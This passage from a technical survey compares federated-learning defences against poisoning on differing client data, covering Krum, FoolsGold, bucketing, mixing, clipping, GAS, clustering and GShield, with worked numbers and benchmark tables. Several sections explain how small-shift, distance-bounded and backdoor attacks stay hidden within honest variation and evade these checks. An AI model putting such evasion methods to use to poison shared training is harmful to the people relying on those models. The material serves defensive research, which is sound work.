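| Plain average | 95.2 / 94.7 | 77.7 / 62.5 | 85.0 / 83.6 | 90.9 / 75.7 |
| Krum | 94.5 / 75.7 | 11.7 / 39.0 | 96.8 / 86.7 | 20.0 / 45.8 |
| FoolsGold | 69.6 / 62.4 | 58.4 / 21.7 | 42.6 / 24.8 | 76.0 / 35.5 |
| FLTrust | 97.4 / 89.5 | 20.1 / 20.4 | 97.9 / 91.9 | 21.0 / 13.8 |
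| FLAME | 97.0 / 88.5 | 11.8 / 30.3 | 98.8 / 96.8 | 6.3 / 40.3 |

Krum and FLAME let more attacks through on non-IID data and FoolsGold let fewer, as their premises predict. The evidence for FoolsGold is weak, though, because its accuracy was the lowest in every column and fell further on non-IID data. A model that classifies only 24.8% of digits correctly is not a success, even if few attacks on it work. Zhang and colleagues attribute FoolsGold's poor results to settings that do not adapt to the dataset.

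A defence can keep attack success low and still damage the model. On CIFAR-10, Krum kept attack success at about 8 to 11% on both IID and non-IID data, but with gradients the model's accuracy dropped from 72.6% to 44.6% when the data became non-IID. FLTrust had the opposite weakness on the same dataset: it kept accuracy at 65.9% or above but let about 46% of the attacks succeed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost none of the defences is robust on non-IID data.

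### Data that suit one check and defeat the other

Skewed data undermine checks that reward agreement, while similar data and small groups of honest clients that resemble one another undermine checks that punish it. The benchmark does not test such groups, but their effect is easy to calculate. Suppose ten honest clients send updates of length 1, with no noise and no attackers, and Krum is set to allow for three attackers. Clients with the same kind of data send identical updates, and clients with different kinds send perpendicular ones.

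| Honest clients' data | What Krum uses | What FoolsGold uses |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | one update, identical to the average | nothing, since every raw weight is 0 |
| All different | one client of ten | all ten clients |
| Groups of four, three, two and one | one client from the group of four | only the client without a group |

Both rules fail in the last row. Krum trains only on the most common kind of data and FoolsGold only on the rarest, so each ignores at least six of the ten clients. Real updates are never identical, and FoolsGold's rescaling restores some of the weights when clients are almost equally similar. But FoolsGold still excluded the honest hospitals in Tertulino and colleagues' study in much the same way.

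The conditions in the two methods' proofs are far apart. With 100 clients and 20 attackers, the adapted Krum has $\kappa = 8$, so its output is guaranteed to point downhill only if $\zeta^2 < m/8$ (ignoring noise). FoolsGold's proof requires the ideal updates of any two honest clients to have a cosine of at most 0.38. If all pairs are equally similar, the formula $m/(m+\zeta^2)$ means that $\zeta^2 > 1.6\,m$. When $\zeta^2$ is between $m/8$ and $1.6\,m$, neither proof applies, but either method may still work because both conditions are sufficient rather than necessary.

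The same clients can cross this whole range in one training run. If $\zeta^2$ stays at 4 while the shared gradient shrinks, Krum's guarantee holds while $m$ is above 32, and FoolsGold's condition holds once $m$ is below about 2.5. A server could in principle start with Krum and switch to FoolsGold, but to time the switch it would need to estimate $m$ and $\zeta^2$ from honest updates alone, which requires already knowing which clients are honest.

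## Methods meant to make the checks work on differing data

No aggregation rule can guarantee an error much below $\delta\zeta^2/4$, but Krum and the median do far worse than that on sorted data, so there is room for improvement. The methods below all need something the original rules did not, such as more clients, a good estimate of the number of attackers, clients that return every round, or an early period without attacks.

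### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues propose averaging updates in small random groups before comparing them:

1. The server shuffles the updates and divides them into groups of $s$, called buckets.
2. It averages the updates in each bucket.
3. It applies Krum, the median or another rule to the bucket averages.

Suppose there are 20 honest clients, of which twelve send −1 and eight send +1. The mean is −0.2 and the median is −1. Shuffling the clients into buckets of two ($s = 2$) gives ten averages, each −1, 0 or +1, and the median of these averages is 0 in 92% of shuffles. The median's typical distance from the mean therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

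Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between two buckets of $s$ honest clients is $1/s$ of that between two honest clients. But one attacker contaminates a whole bucket, so the contaminated share can be up to $s$ times larger. With 20 clients, two attackers and $s = 2$, there are ten buckets, and the attackers land in different ones with probability 18/19. In that case 20% of the inputs are bad instead of 10%, which Krum still tolerates. With $s = 4$ there are only five buckets, and usually two are bad, which is too many for Krum. With $s = 5$, two of the four buckets are usually bad, and no rule can help when half the inputs are bad.

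Bucketing does not help four hospitals with one attacker, because pairing them leaves two buckets, one of which contains the attacker, and the median of two values is their average. Six hospitals with one attacker make three buckets, which is enough for the median but not for Krum. If two of the six are attackers, they contaminate two of the three buckets four times out of five.

The next table repeats the two sorted-digit experiments from the previous section with $s = 2$. It gives accuracy without and then with bucketing.

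| Rule | No attackers, unequal digits | Five copiers among 25 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89.9% → 93.3% | 37.3% → 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% → 95.6% | 64.3% → 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% → 97.3% | 78.9% → 91.2% |
| Plain average | 98.8% → 98.7% | 92.7% → 92.7% |

Bucketing helped every robust rule, but none of them beat plain averaging, because neither experiment included an attack that averaging handles badly.

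In Errami and Bergou's tests with 25 clients, bucketing helped when five clients were malicious and the clients' data mixes were drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1. It stopped helping with ten malicious clients, or with α = 0.01. The first failure occurs because ten attackers leave, on average, only about five of the 13 buckets without an attacker.

One proposed method keeps every update and gives suspicious ones less weight. The server divides a constant by each client's suspicion score, for example its Krum score, and uses a constant nine times smaller for clients that the rule would have rejected. Krum's score grows with squared distance, so an attacker that doubles the length of an already distant update loses about three quarters of its weight, and its influence on the sum falls by about half. Of the approaches tested, only this one still learned at α = 0.01, but it has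 no proof for non-IID data.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* proposes nearest-neighbour mixing as an alternative to bucketing, because an unlucky shuffle in bucketing can put attackers in a majority of the buckets. Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself. The server then applies its usual rule to the $n$ mixed updates.

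In the example with twelve clients at −1 and eight at +1, if the server allows for two attackers, each client's mixed value is the average of its 18 nearest updates, counting its own. For a client at −1, these are twelve updates at −1 and six at +1, which average −0.33. A client at +1 gets −0.11. The median is now −0.33, compared with a true mean of −0.2. The method also works for four hospitals with one attacker, where each mixed update averages three hospitals.

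The server has to know $f$ and compare every pair of clients, as Krum does. If a rule has robustness coefficient $\kappa$, mixing gives it a new coefficient of at most

$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, show that the guarantee improves only if the fraction of clients that are attackers, $f/n$, is below $\kappa/(8+9\kappa)$, which is always below 1/9, or about 11%. For Krum with 100 clients, the bound falls from 6.1 to 1.2 when there are two attackers, but rises from 8 to 18 when there are 20.

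The experimental results are much better than the bound suggests. In one experiment, four of 17 clients were malicious and the others held very uneven mixes of MNIST digits (α = 0.1). The table gives each method's accuracy under the worst of five attacks. Without attackers, averaging reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
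| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

These are the highest accuracies reached at any point in the run, so they somewhat overstate performance. Bucketing made the geometric median worse, probably because four attackers can contaminate four of the nine buckets.

Wang and colleagues compared bucketing and mixing again on MNIST, with 20 clients. They shuffled part of the data and sorted the rest by digit. With half of the data sorted, rules with bucketing failed once there were more than four attackers, while rules with mixing kept high accuracy with nine. With six attackers and more than 80% of the data sorted, mixing failed too. When honest clients differ that much, attackers are more likely to be among a client's nearest neighbours, and mixing then spreads their updates into the honest ones.

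### Centred clipping and client momentum

Bucketing and mixing use only the current round. EPFL Center for Digital Trust's *Byzantine Robust Optimizer* describes a method that also uses the past, by combining iterative clipping with client momentum. The server starts from a guess $v$ of the honest average, usually the result of the previous round, and limits how far each client can pull it:

$$v + \frac1n\sum_i (x_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right).$$

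Here $x_i$ is client $i$'s update and $\tau$ is the clipping radius. The five honest updates from the Krum example are centred on (4, 4), and an attacker sends (−44, −44). With $v = (4,4)$ and $\tau = 2$, the honest updates pass unchanged. The server shortens the attacker's difference from $v$ to length 2 and divides it by six, so the result is about (3.76, 3.76), compared with (−4, −4) for the plain average.

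Unlike Krum, centred clipping doesn't discard anyone. An honest client with unusual data still contributes, though no more than an attacker at the same distance. In the two sorted-digit experiments above, centred clipping reached 98.8% and 91.5% without bucketing, far better than Krum or the median.

In the momentum part, each client sends a running average of its recent gradients. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, this divides the noise variance by 19 if the gradient barely changes between rounds. For $m = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 100$ and batches of 10, the expected cosine between two honest clients with the same kind of data rises from 0.09 to 0.65. If their data differ, with $\zeta^2 = 4$, it rises only from 0.07 to 0.18. Like summing over rounds, momentum requires clients to take part often.

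The radius is difficult to choose because it should match the spread of honest updates, which the server doesn't know and which changes during training. Karimireddy and colleagues used a fixed formula that worked well in their experiments and left choosing the radius automatically as an open problem.

Gaucher and colleagues later proved a coefficient of $2f/(n-3f)$ for a rule closely related to this method. With 100 clients, 20 of them attackers, the coefficient is 1, compared with 8 for Krum and 7.1 for the geometric median. No rule can have a coefficient below 0.33 in this setting. Ignoring noise, the output of Gaucher and colleagues' rule points downhill whenever $\zeta^2 < m$, while for Krum the condition is $\zeta^2 < m/8$. This version of the guarantee requires fewer than a third of the clients to be malicious.

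### The truncated-quadratic rule

Clipping limits an attacker's influence but never removes it. Wang and colleagues show this with 19 points in a plane, ten honest ones scattered around (0, 0) and nine attackers near (10, 10). Even when the server starts from the exact honest average, repeated clipping moves the result towards the attackers and leaves it there. Wang and colleagues prove that this bias grows with the share of attackers and with how much the honest clients differ.

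Their truncated-quadratic rule ignores any update farther than $\tau$ from the current guess. The server averages the pulls of the remaining updates, moves its guess and repeats. In the six-client example, the rule returns exactly (4, 4).

When the guess is right, the theory sets the radius $\tau$ to $\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$ times the typical distance of an honest update from the honest average. The server estimates that average and distance from medians. With 20% attackers ($\delta = 0.2$), the radius is twice the typical distance, and an honest client whose update is farther out has no influence on the round. If the server doesn't know $\delta$ and assumes the worst case of almost half, the radius shrinks to about the typical distance, and many honest clients fall outside it. Wang and colleagues prove that the rule stays robust under this assumption, but with a larger possible error.

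The table shows accuracy on MNIST with 20 clients, seven of them malicious, and half of the data sorted.

| Attack | Clipping-type rule (Huber) | Coordinate-wise median | Truncated quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign | 9.8% | 83.6% | 95.4% |
| Enlarged update opposed to the honest average | 81.5% | 57.8% | 96.5% |
| Small shift within the honest spread | 94.3% | 91.9% | 91.5% |
| Copying an honest client | 96.0% | 92.1% | 94.1% |

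The new rule does best against large, conspicuous updates but does slightly worse than clipping against inconspicuous ones, which it can't separate from honest updates. Its proven coefficient is the same as the one Wang and colleagues derive for clipping, so its advantage is in the experiments rather than the bound. On CIFAR-10, with four attackers among 25 clients and 40% of the data sorted, its lowest accuracy across six attacks was 68.2%, compared with 53.3% for the next best rule, the geometric median.

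### GAS: comparing pieces of the update

The distance between two updates combines the differences in every weight, so an attacker can hide a large change to one weight. Suppose honest updates to a model with a million weights differ from one another by about 1 in each weight. The squared distance between two of them is then about 1,000,000. An attacker sends the exact honest average with one weight changed by 500. The squared distance from this update to an honest one is about 500,000 + 250,000 = 750,000, so by this measure it looks more typical than the honest updates.

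Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting*, respond with a method called GAS:

1. The server divides the weights at random into $p$ sets, which cuts every update into $p$ pieces.
2. It applies a robust rule such as Multi-Krum to each set of pieces separately.
3. It measures how far each client's piece is from the rule's output and adds up these distances over all the pieces.
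4. It averages the complete updates of the $n-f$ clients with the lowest totals.

The robust rule supplies only a reference, and the final step averages as many updates as there are honest clients, so training doesn't rely on one client's data as it does with Krum. The method needs $f$, although a wrong value did limited damage in the tests. With 20% attackers, Multi-Krum with GAS reached 55.7% when the server removed the right number of clients, 54.3% when it removed 10% and 50.5% when it removed 30%.

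In the main experiments, 20% of clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, 50 clients held data mixes drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with a concentration of 0.5. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters from 3,597 writers, so its clients naturally differ in both handwriting and label mix. The table gives the lowest accuracy across six attacks.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, with bucketing | CIFAR-10, with GAS | FEMNIST, alone | FEMNIST, with GAS |
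|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 23.7% | 43.5% | 49.2% | 12.3% | 57.5% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 28.8% | 47.1% | 46.6% | 50.7% | 65.8% |
| Geometric median | 15.4% | 47.5% | 52.6% | 5.5% | 69.2% |

The gains are large, but most start from very low scores. Against one attack on CIFAR-10 with 30% malicious clients, Multi-Krum scored 10.0% alone and 34.7% with GAS.

Splitting doesn't fully solve the problem in the million-weight example. With 10,000 pieces of 100 weights, the rule would easily reject the attacker's altered piece and keep it out of the reference. But each honest piece is about 7 from the reference, so an honest client's distances add up to about 70,000. The attacker's total is only about 500, because all its other pieces match the reference. It therefore ranks among the most trustworthy clients, and step 4 includes its whole update.

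### Clustering clients before checking them

Another approach is to compare each client only with clients that have similar data. Sattler and colleagues introduced clustering by cosine similarity for clients whose data conflict, and in a 2020 paper they also used it as a defence. In the defence, the server groups the clients by the angles between their updates and averages only the largest group. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, note that an oversized update can enter the largest group if its direction is similar to the group's.

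Averaging only the largest group also has the same problem as Krum on skewed data. If 20 honest clients each hold examples of a single digit, with two clients per digit, and the server puts each digit's clients in a separate group, it trains on only one digit. Three attackers that send similar updates would form the largest group, although they are only 13% of the 23 clients.

The alternative is to train a separate model for each group and run a robust rule inside it. Tao, Yang and Kulkarni (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning*, use the trimmed mean or the median as the rule. If the clustering is right, honest clients in the same group have the same data distribution, so the IID assumption behind these rules holds within each group.

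*MUDGUARD* (2022) aggregates each group of clients separately and returns the result only to that group's members, so malicious clients in a group of their own poison their own model and do little harm to others. This can work even when most clients are malicious. Honest updates stop pointing the same way late in training, so *MUDGUARD* subtracts each update's mean or keeps only the signs of its entries before comparing updates, rather than using plain cosine similarity.

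Attackers that join an honest group are more dangerous, because each group has fewer honest members to outvote them. If each digit has two honest clients, two attackers imitating one digit's holders make up half of that group but only 9% of all clients. Vo, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *Practical Poisoning Attacks with Limited Byzantine Clients in Clustered Federated Learning* that existing robust defences are inadequate for clustered training. Their attacks need only a few malicious clients.

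*Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (2023) lets each client choose its own group. A client sends its current model to all the others, and each returns a gradient computed at that model. The client keeps the gradients closest to its own and averages them. Because a client can trust its own gradient, it has the reference that a server lacks. With 100 clients, the method requires about 10,000 gradient computations per step instead of 100. A client with rare data also gets little help from the others.

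A server with a small trusted dataset can instead cluster clients by their models' loss on that data. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) uses this approach to separate clients with low losses from those with high losses. The server doesn't need to know the number of attackers, and the method outperformed Krum, Multi-Krum and the median with up to 50% malicious clients. Like FLTrust, it can misjudge honest clients whose data the trusted dataset barely covers.

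### GShield: learning normal behaviour from early rounds

The server can also learn how similar honest clients normally are, if it can observe them before any attack. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the first few rounds contain no malicious clients. In each of these "safe rounds", the server computes cosine similarities between the clients' last-layer gradients, splits the clients into two clusters and keeps the larger, denser one. It then averages the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that cluster's similarity scores over the safe rounds.

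It then accepts a client only if the client's score lies within a chosen number of standard deviations of $\mu$. This test rejects clients that are too similar as well as clients that are too different, so in principle it could catch both scattered attackers and near-identical sybils, which neither Krum nor FoolsGold can do alone.

Sameera and colleagues tested it with 50 clients, half taking part in each round, and drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5. They compared it with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME. The attackers relabelled one class as another. The table shows how often the final model recognised the attacked class with 25% of the clients malicious after five safe rounds.

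| Dataset | Best of the four other defences | GShield |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 (network traffic) | 0.2% | 76.8% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (network traffic) | 59.9% | 83.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.8% | 92.3% |
| EMNIST digits | 87.3% | 97.9% |

GShield's advantage was large on network traffic and smaller on images. With 15 safe rounds, GShield and FLAME were nearly equal on Fashion-MNIST, at 94.0% and 93.7%. The experiments tested only label-flipping attacks, with at most 25% malicious clients.

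The tests also guaranteed a clean start, since the malicious clients joined only after the safe rounds. A real attacker could be present from the beginning and shape the baseline. Behaving honestly for the first five rounds would not help it much, because GShield scores updates and does not build up trust in individual clients.

A baseline from early training may also go out of date, because the cosines between honest clients fall as the shared gradient shrinks. A narrow range around an early value could later exclude almost every honest client. GShield keeps $\mu$ and $\sigma$ fixed after the safe rounds, and its runs lasted only 50 rounds on images and 100 on network traffic. A longer run would need to update both values using clients that the server can no longer assume are honest.

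## How much harm fits inside honest variation

GShield accepts any client whose similarity score lies within a tolerance. Every other check of this kind also needs a tolerance, because honest updates differ from one another. An attacker can therefore submit a harmful update that stays within the tolerance. In the extreme case, the attacker copies an honest client's update, which no check on a single update can detect. Otherwise, the damage depends on how widely honest updates vary.

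### A shift of one standard deviation

Consider a single weight. Honest clients propose changes that follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. A fifth of the clients are attackers, and each proposes −1, one standard deviation below the honest mean. About 16% of honest clients propose something lower still, so −1 is an ordinary value. The average becomes

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6,$$

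and the weight moves 40% less than it should.

If the honest standard deviation is 0.2, a shift of one standard deviation means proposing 0.8. The average is then 0.96, a loss of only 4%. In general, a fraction $\delta$ of clients that shift by $k$ standard deviations of size $s$ lower the average by $\delta k s$. Over a whole update, $s^2$ corresponds to $\zeta^2 + \sigma^2/b$, so different data and small batches both give attackers more room. (Identical values from every attacker would alert FoolsGold, but it copes badly with sybils that coordinate to look different.)

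The attackers' shift is hard to detect from one round's average. With 20 clients, 16 of them honest, the honest clients' random variation alone gives the average a standard deviation of 0.4, the same size as the shift. If that variation is gradient noise, it partly cancels over many rounds, while the shift accumulates. After 100 rounds, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 4 and the shift totals 40, so the weight has moved by about 60 units instead of 100.

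The shift matters more near the end of training, when the honest mean approaches zero. Progress stops when the honest mean equals $\delta k s$, because the attackers' shift then cancels it exactly. This threshold is 0.4 when the standard deviation is 2, and 0.04 when it is 0.2.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) show in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that no aggregation rule can guarantee a squared error below order $\delta\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ is the average squared distance between two honest updates. For the two standard deviations above, $\delta\rho^2$ is 1.6 and 0.016. The worst cases involve honest clients that occasionally send extreme values, which a rule can't tell from attacks, so an attacker can do less harm than this when honest updates are normally distributed.

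### The cost of a tighter check

The server could narrow its tolerance, but it would then reject honest clients too. Suppose it knows the honest mean and standard deviation exactly, and removes every client more than $k$ standard deviations from the mean. The attackers all stay just inside the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Honest clients removed | Average, standard deviation 2 | Average, standard deviation 0.2 |
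|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | −0.20 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 32% | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.61 | 0.96 |

Tightening the cut-off from 1 to 0.5 halves the attackers' shift, but it also removes almost twice as many honest clients, which raises the attackers' share of the accepted clients from 27% to 40%. The average therefore improves only modestly. Even a loose cut-off limits the damage when honest clients vary little, but no cut-off in the table works well when they vary widely.

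Honest updates may not be symmetric either, and then a robust rule loses accuracy without any attack. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of values with density $3/x^4$ above 1. The mean is 1.5 and the median is 1.26, so a server that uses the median takes a step 16% too short no matter how many clients it has. They expect such skewed noise in language tasks and on unbalanced datasets, and nearly normal noise in standard image recognition with large batches. *On the Tension Between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang et al., 2025) proves lower bounds on how fast gradient descent can converge with robust rules, and these bounds show a similar trade-off between robustness and performance when nobody attacks.

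### Near the honest average but pointing the wrong way

Most guarantees for robust rules limit the distance between the rule's output and the honest average. They say nothing directly about its direction. Suppose the rule's error is (−0.4, −0.6), which has length 0.72:

| Honest average | Output of the rule | Distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (2.6, 3.4) | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | (−0.1, −0.2) | 0.72 | −0.98 |

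The same error is harmless in the first row and reverses the step in the second. A bound on distance guarantees a downhill step only if it keeps the error shorter than the honest average. This is why Krum's guarantee fails when participants' data differ widely.

The average of the honest clients' gradients is small late in training, and also when clients' data pull the model in different directions. Late in training, an attacker limited to errors of a fixed size can't push the model arbitrarily far from the optimum, because the average typically grows with distance until it outweighs the error. Training then hovers at that distance. But if the differences among honest clients' gradients grow along with the average, the error grows too, and training may never recover.

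### Backdoors and whole-vector similarity

A targeted attack needs to change the model's behavior on only a few inputs, so the change to the update can be small. Suppose an honest update has length 1 and the attacker adds a harmful component of length 0.1 at right angles to it. The cosine between the altered update and the original is $1/\sqrt{1.01}$, or 0.995. If the added component is also perpendicular to another client's update, a cosine of 0.5 with that client falls to 0.498. Differences between honest clients are usually much larger than this change.

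The harmful component can still accumulate. If ten of 100 clients send it, it adds a length of 0.01 to the average each round, or 1 over 100 rounds if nothing opposes it. In the sorted-digit experiment, the sybils had to outweigh one honest client that held the digit they attacked. With a backdoor, usually no honest client has any images with the trigger, so honest training may do little to reverse it. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the length of honest gradients lies in a small number of weights. Some backdoors last longer because they change weights that honest clients rarely change.

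*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) includes measurements on Sent140, a collection of tweets, and ImageNet-fruits, an image dataset. The table gives accuracy on normal inputs followed by attack success:

| Dataset and attack | Plain average | Coordinate-wise median | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, no attack | 66.0% / – | 67.3% / – | 58.9% / – |
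| Tweets, enlarged updates | 65.9% / 99.5% | 64.5% / 100% | 59.2% / 23.2% |
| Tweets, small shift | 68.7% / 100% | 53.1% / 80.1% | 65.1% / 12.2% |
| Fruit, no attack | 51.7% / – | 50.9% / – | 49.2% / – |
| Fruit, enlarged updates | 49.4% / 88.1% | 46.7% / 84.2% | 49.4% / 10.2% |
| Fruit, small shift | 48.8% / 100% | 46.9% / 13.2% | 50.2% / 95.2% |

With plain averaging on tweets, an almost perfect backdoor lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point, so a server that monitors only accuracy would miss it. On tweets, FLAME largely stopped both the enlarged updates and the small shift. On fruit, it stopped the enlarged updates, but the small shift succeeded 95.2% of the time, and accuracy was a point higher than without an attack.

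Other results on backdoors vary as much, so a defense's success against one backdoor is apparently weak evidence that it will stop another. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) reports that Krum and Bulyan failed to reduce attack success even on IID data and did worse on non-IID data, whereas Krum blocked most attacks on IID MNIST in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

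### Three families of hidden attack

Several published untargeted attacks exploit honest variation. Small-shift attacks, of which "A Little Is Enough" is the best known, keep each harmful update within the normal spread of honest ones. Inner-product attacks exploit the fact that an update can be close to the honest ones and still point in a different direction, and they make the combined update point against the honest average. Distance-bounded attacks, such as Min-Max and Min-Sum, keep the harmful update no farther from the honest updates than the honest updates are from one another.

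Zhang and colleagues measured the final accuracy under each attack, averaged over all the defences in their benchmark. These are the results when clients sent gradients:

| Attack | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 93.7% | 74.7% | 63.0% |
| Small shift | 88.7% | 31.6% | 74.4% | 57.7% |
| Inner product | 67.3% | 42.1% | 69.5% | 55.3% |
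| Distance-bounded (Min-Max) | 87.2% | 27.6% | 67.1% | 49.9% |
| Reversed sign | 51.5% | 42.3% | 57.8% | 44.9% |

On MNIST, the small-shift and distance-bounded attacks did modest damage with IID data and ruined the model with non-IID data, as the calculation for one weight predicts. On CIFAR-10, the small shift did almost nothing on IID data, and reversing the sign did more harm than any of the hidden attacks, even on non-IID data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attack designed too heavily to evade detection can lose much of its effect. However, with pseudo-gradients on IID MNIST, the small shift cut accuracy from 98.5% to 53.1%.

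The older attacks may be weak partly because they are poorly calibrated. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*, a 2025 workshop paper, adjusted the small-shift and inner-product attacks, built for IID data, to the wider spread of non-IID updates. They became much more effective and often beat Min-Max and Min-Sum. The paper describes attacks designed for heterogeneous data as often impractical, because they need access to other clients' gradients or a lot of extra computation. It concludes that heterogeneity gives attackers more leeway and that existing defences can degrade dramatically. A defence that survived the older attacks at their original strength may therefore be less robust than its published results suggest.

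Honest outliers leave extra room for harm because harmful updates can resemble them. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) therefore recommends testing defences at several levels of skew and participation, and reporting attack success alongside accuracy.

### Larger batches and longer memory

A server can use larger batches to reduce the harm that fits inside honest variation, if much of that variation is gradient noise. If all of the standard deviation of 2 in the example comes from noise, batches 100 times as large reduce it to 0.2. Larger batches leave fewer steps for the same amount of computation, but that can be worth it. *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) shows that, for a fixed number of gradient computations, the best batch size increases with the fraction of attackers.

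Client momentum has a similar effect without larger batches. With a coefficient of 0.9, it reduces the standard deviation from 2 to 0.46. An attacker that proposes −1 every round still has an average of −1, which is now 4.4 standard deviations from the honest mean. To stay within one standard deviation, it can shift by at most 0.46. If a fifth of the clients do this, they lower the average by 0.09 instead of 0.4.

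Karimireddy and colleagues prove that some use of history is necessary. If a rule's output would be the same after a random reshuffling of the clients' identities in each round, its final error stays at least of order $\delta\sigma^2$ on some simple problems, however long training lasts. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all have this property when they use only the current round's gradients. With client momentum and a suitable robust rule, the bound on the average squared gradient after $T$ rounds shrinks roughly as

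$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n+\delta\right)}.$$

Attackers therefore slow training but don't stop it. With 100 clients, making 20% of them attackers raises the term in brackets from 0.01 to 0.21, so reaching the same bound takes about 21 times as many rounds (ignoring constants).

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 25 clients, five to 11 of them attackers, training with batches of 32. Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule, and centred clipping did best in almost all cases. Without momentum, even centred clipping lost a lot of accuracy to the small-shift attack.

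History helps only if the attackers remain the same clients. If a different set of clients could be malicious in every round, the lower bound would apply to every method, including those with momentum. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering clients in advance so that attackers cannot change identities.

These methods also leave heterogeneity in place, and results on non-IID data are less encouraging. Ergisi and colleagues tested non-IID CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them malicious, and found that momentum did not consistently make robust rules more robust. With IID data, several rules, including Krum and the median, still reached about 80% accuracy under the worst attack.

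Privacy measures can also add noise back. Under local differential privacy, each client randomises what it sends so that the server learns less about its data. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) tested poisoning under this scheme on MNIST and found that skewed data generally made the model more vulnerable. With 15% of clients compromised, Multi-Krum was the stronger defence on nearly IID data, while the trimmed mean was stronger on highly skewed data. Under the trimmed mean, a model trained at α = 1 even did better than one trained at α = 100.

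### How many attackers to expect

The loss $\delta k s$ is proportional to the fraction of attackers, which many experiments set at 20% or more. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is unrealistic for systems that train on phones. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. The paper puts the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for attackers that can only alter training data, and at 0.01% for attackers that break into devices and write the updates themselves. Even 0.01% of a billion is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the paper's estimate of $25 per device, before any running costs.

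At these fractions, the strongest attacks reduced accuracy by at most about one point when the server used Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or a simple limit on the length of updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested slow poisoning, with 0.1% of clients attacking for 5,000 rounds. Accuracy was unaffected with Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points with the length limit. Small shifts had little chance to add up, because a server that draws 50 clients per round would draw no attackers in about 95% of rounds.

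Plain averaging was less robust. Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 82.9%. For handwritten characters, the paper gives two different figures for the loss in this setting, ten points and about two points. But a poorly chosen defence can reduce accuracy far more than the attack does. With 1,000 clients and non-IID data, Krum reached 46.9% on CIFAR-10 without any attacker, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging and 86.2% for Multi-Krum.

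Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, allow more attackers, between 1% and 10% of clients, but let the server choose participants at random, whereas many earlier experiments guaranteed a fixed number of attackers in every round. They calculate that with 100 clients and ten chosen per round, an attacker would have to control at least 71 clients to have a 99% chance of placing four in a round.

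In tests of six backdoor attacks against plain averaging with no defence, several that worked almost everywhere under idealised conditions became unstable or lost much of their effect when clients differed in their data, computing power and connections. On Purchase100, a table of shopping records, one attack reached a high success rate at only one proportion of attackers, and there it also made ordinary accuracy collapse, which an operator would notice. But on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, several attacks still succeeded most of the time. Having more attackers did not always help, and a high success rate in the last round was sometimes absent a few rounds earlier or later.

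Both papers focus on large populations of devices, but in a small group each participant is a larger share of the clients. One hospital among four is 25%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in such groups because organisations sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. That argument depends on motives and security, so it doesn't carry over to open training networks, where anyone with enough computing power can join. The Covenant-72B run combined 16.9 updates per round on average, so with equal weights a single peer accounted for about 6% of the combined update, and a party with two accepted accounts would have had about 12%.

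## Measuring similarity without exposing the updates

Almost every check described so far requires someone to read the individual updates, which can reveal a lot about the data behind them.

### What one gradient gives away

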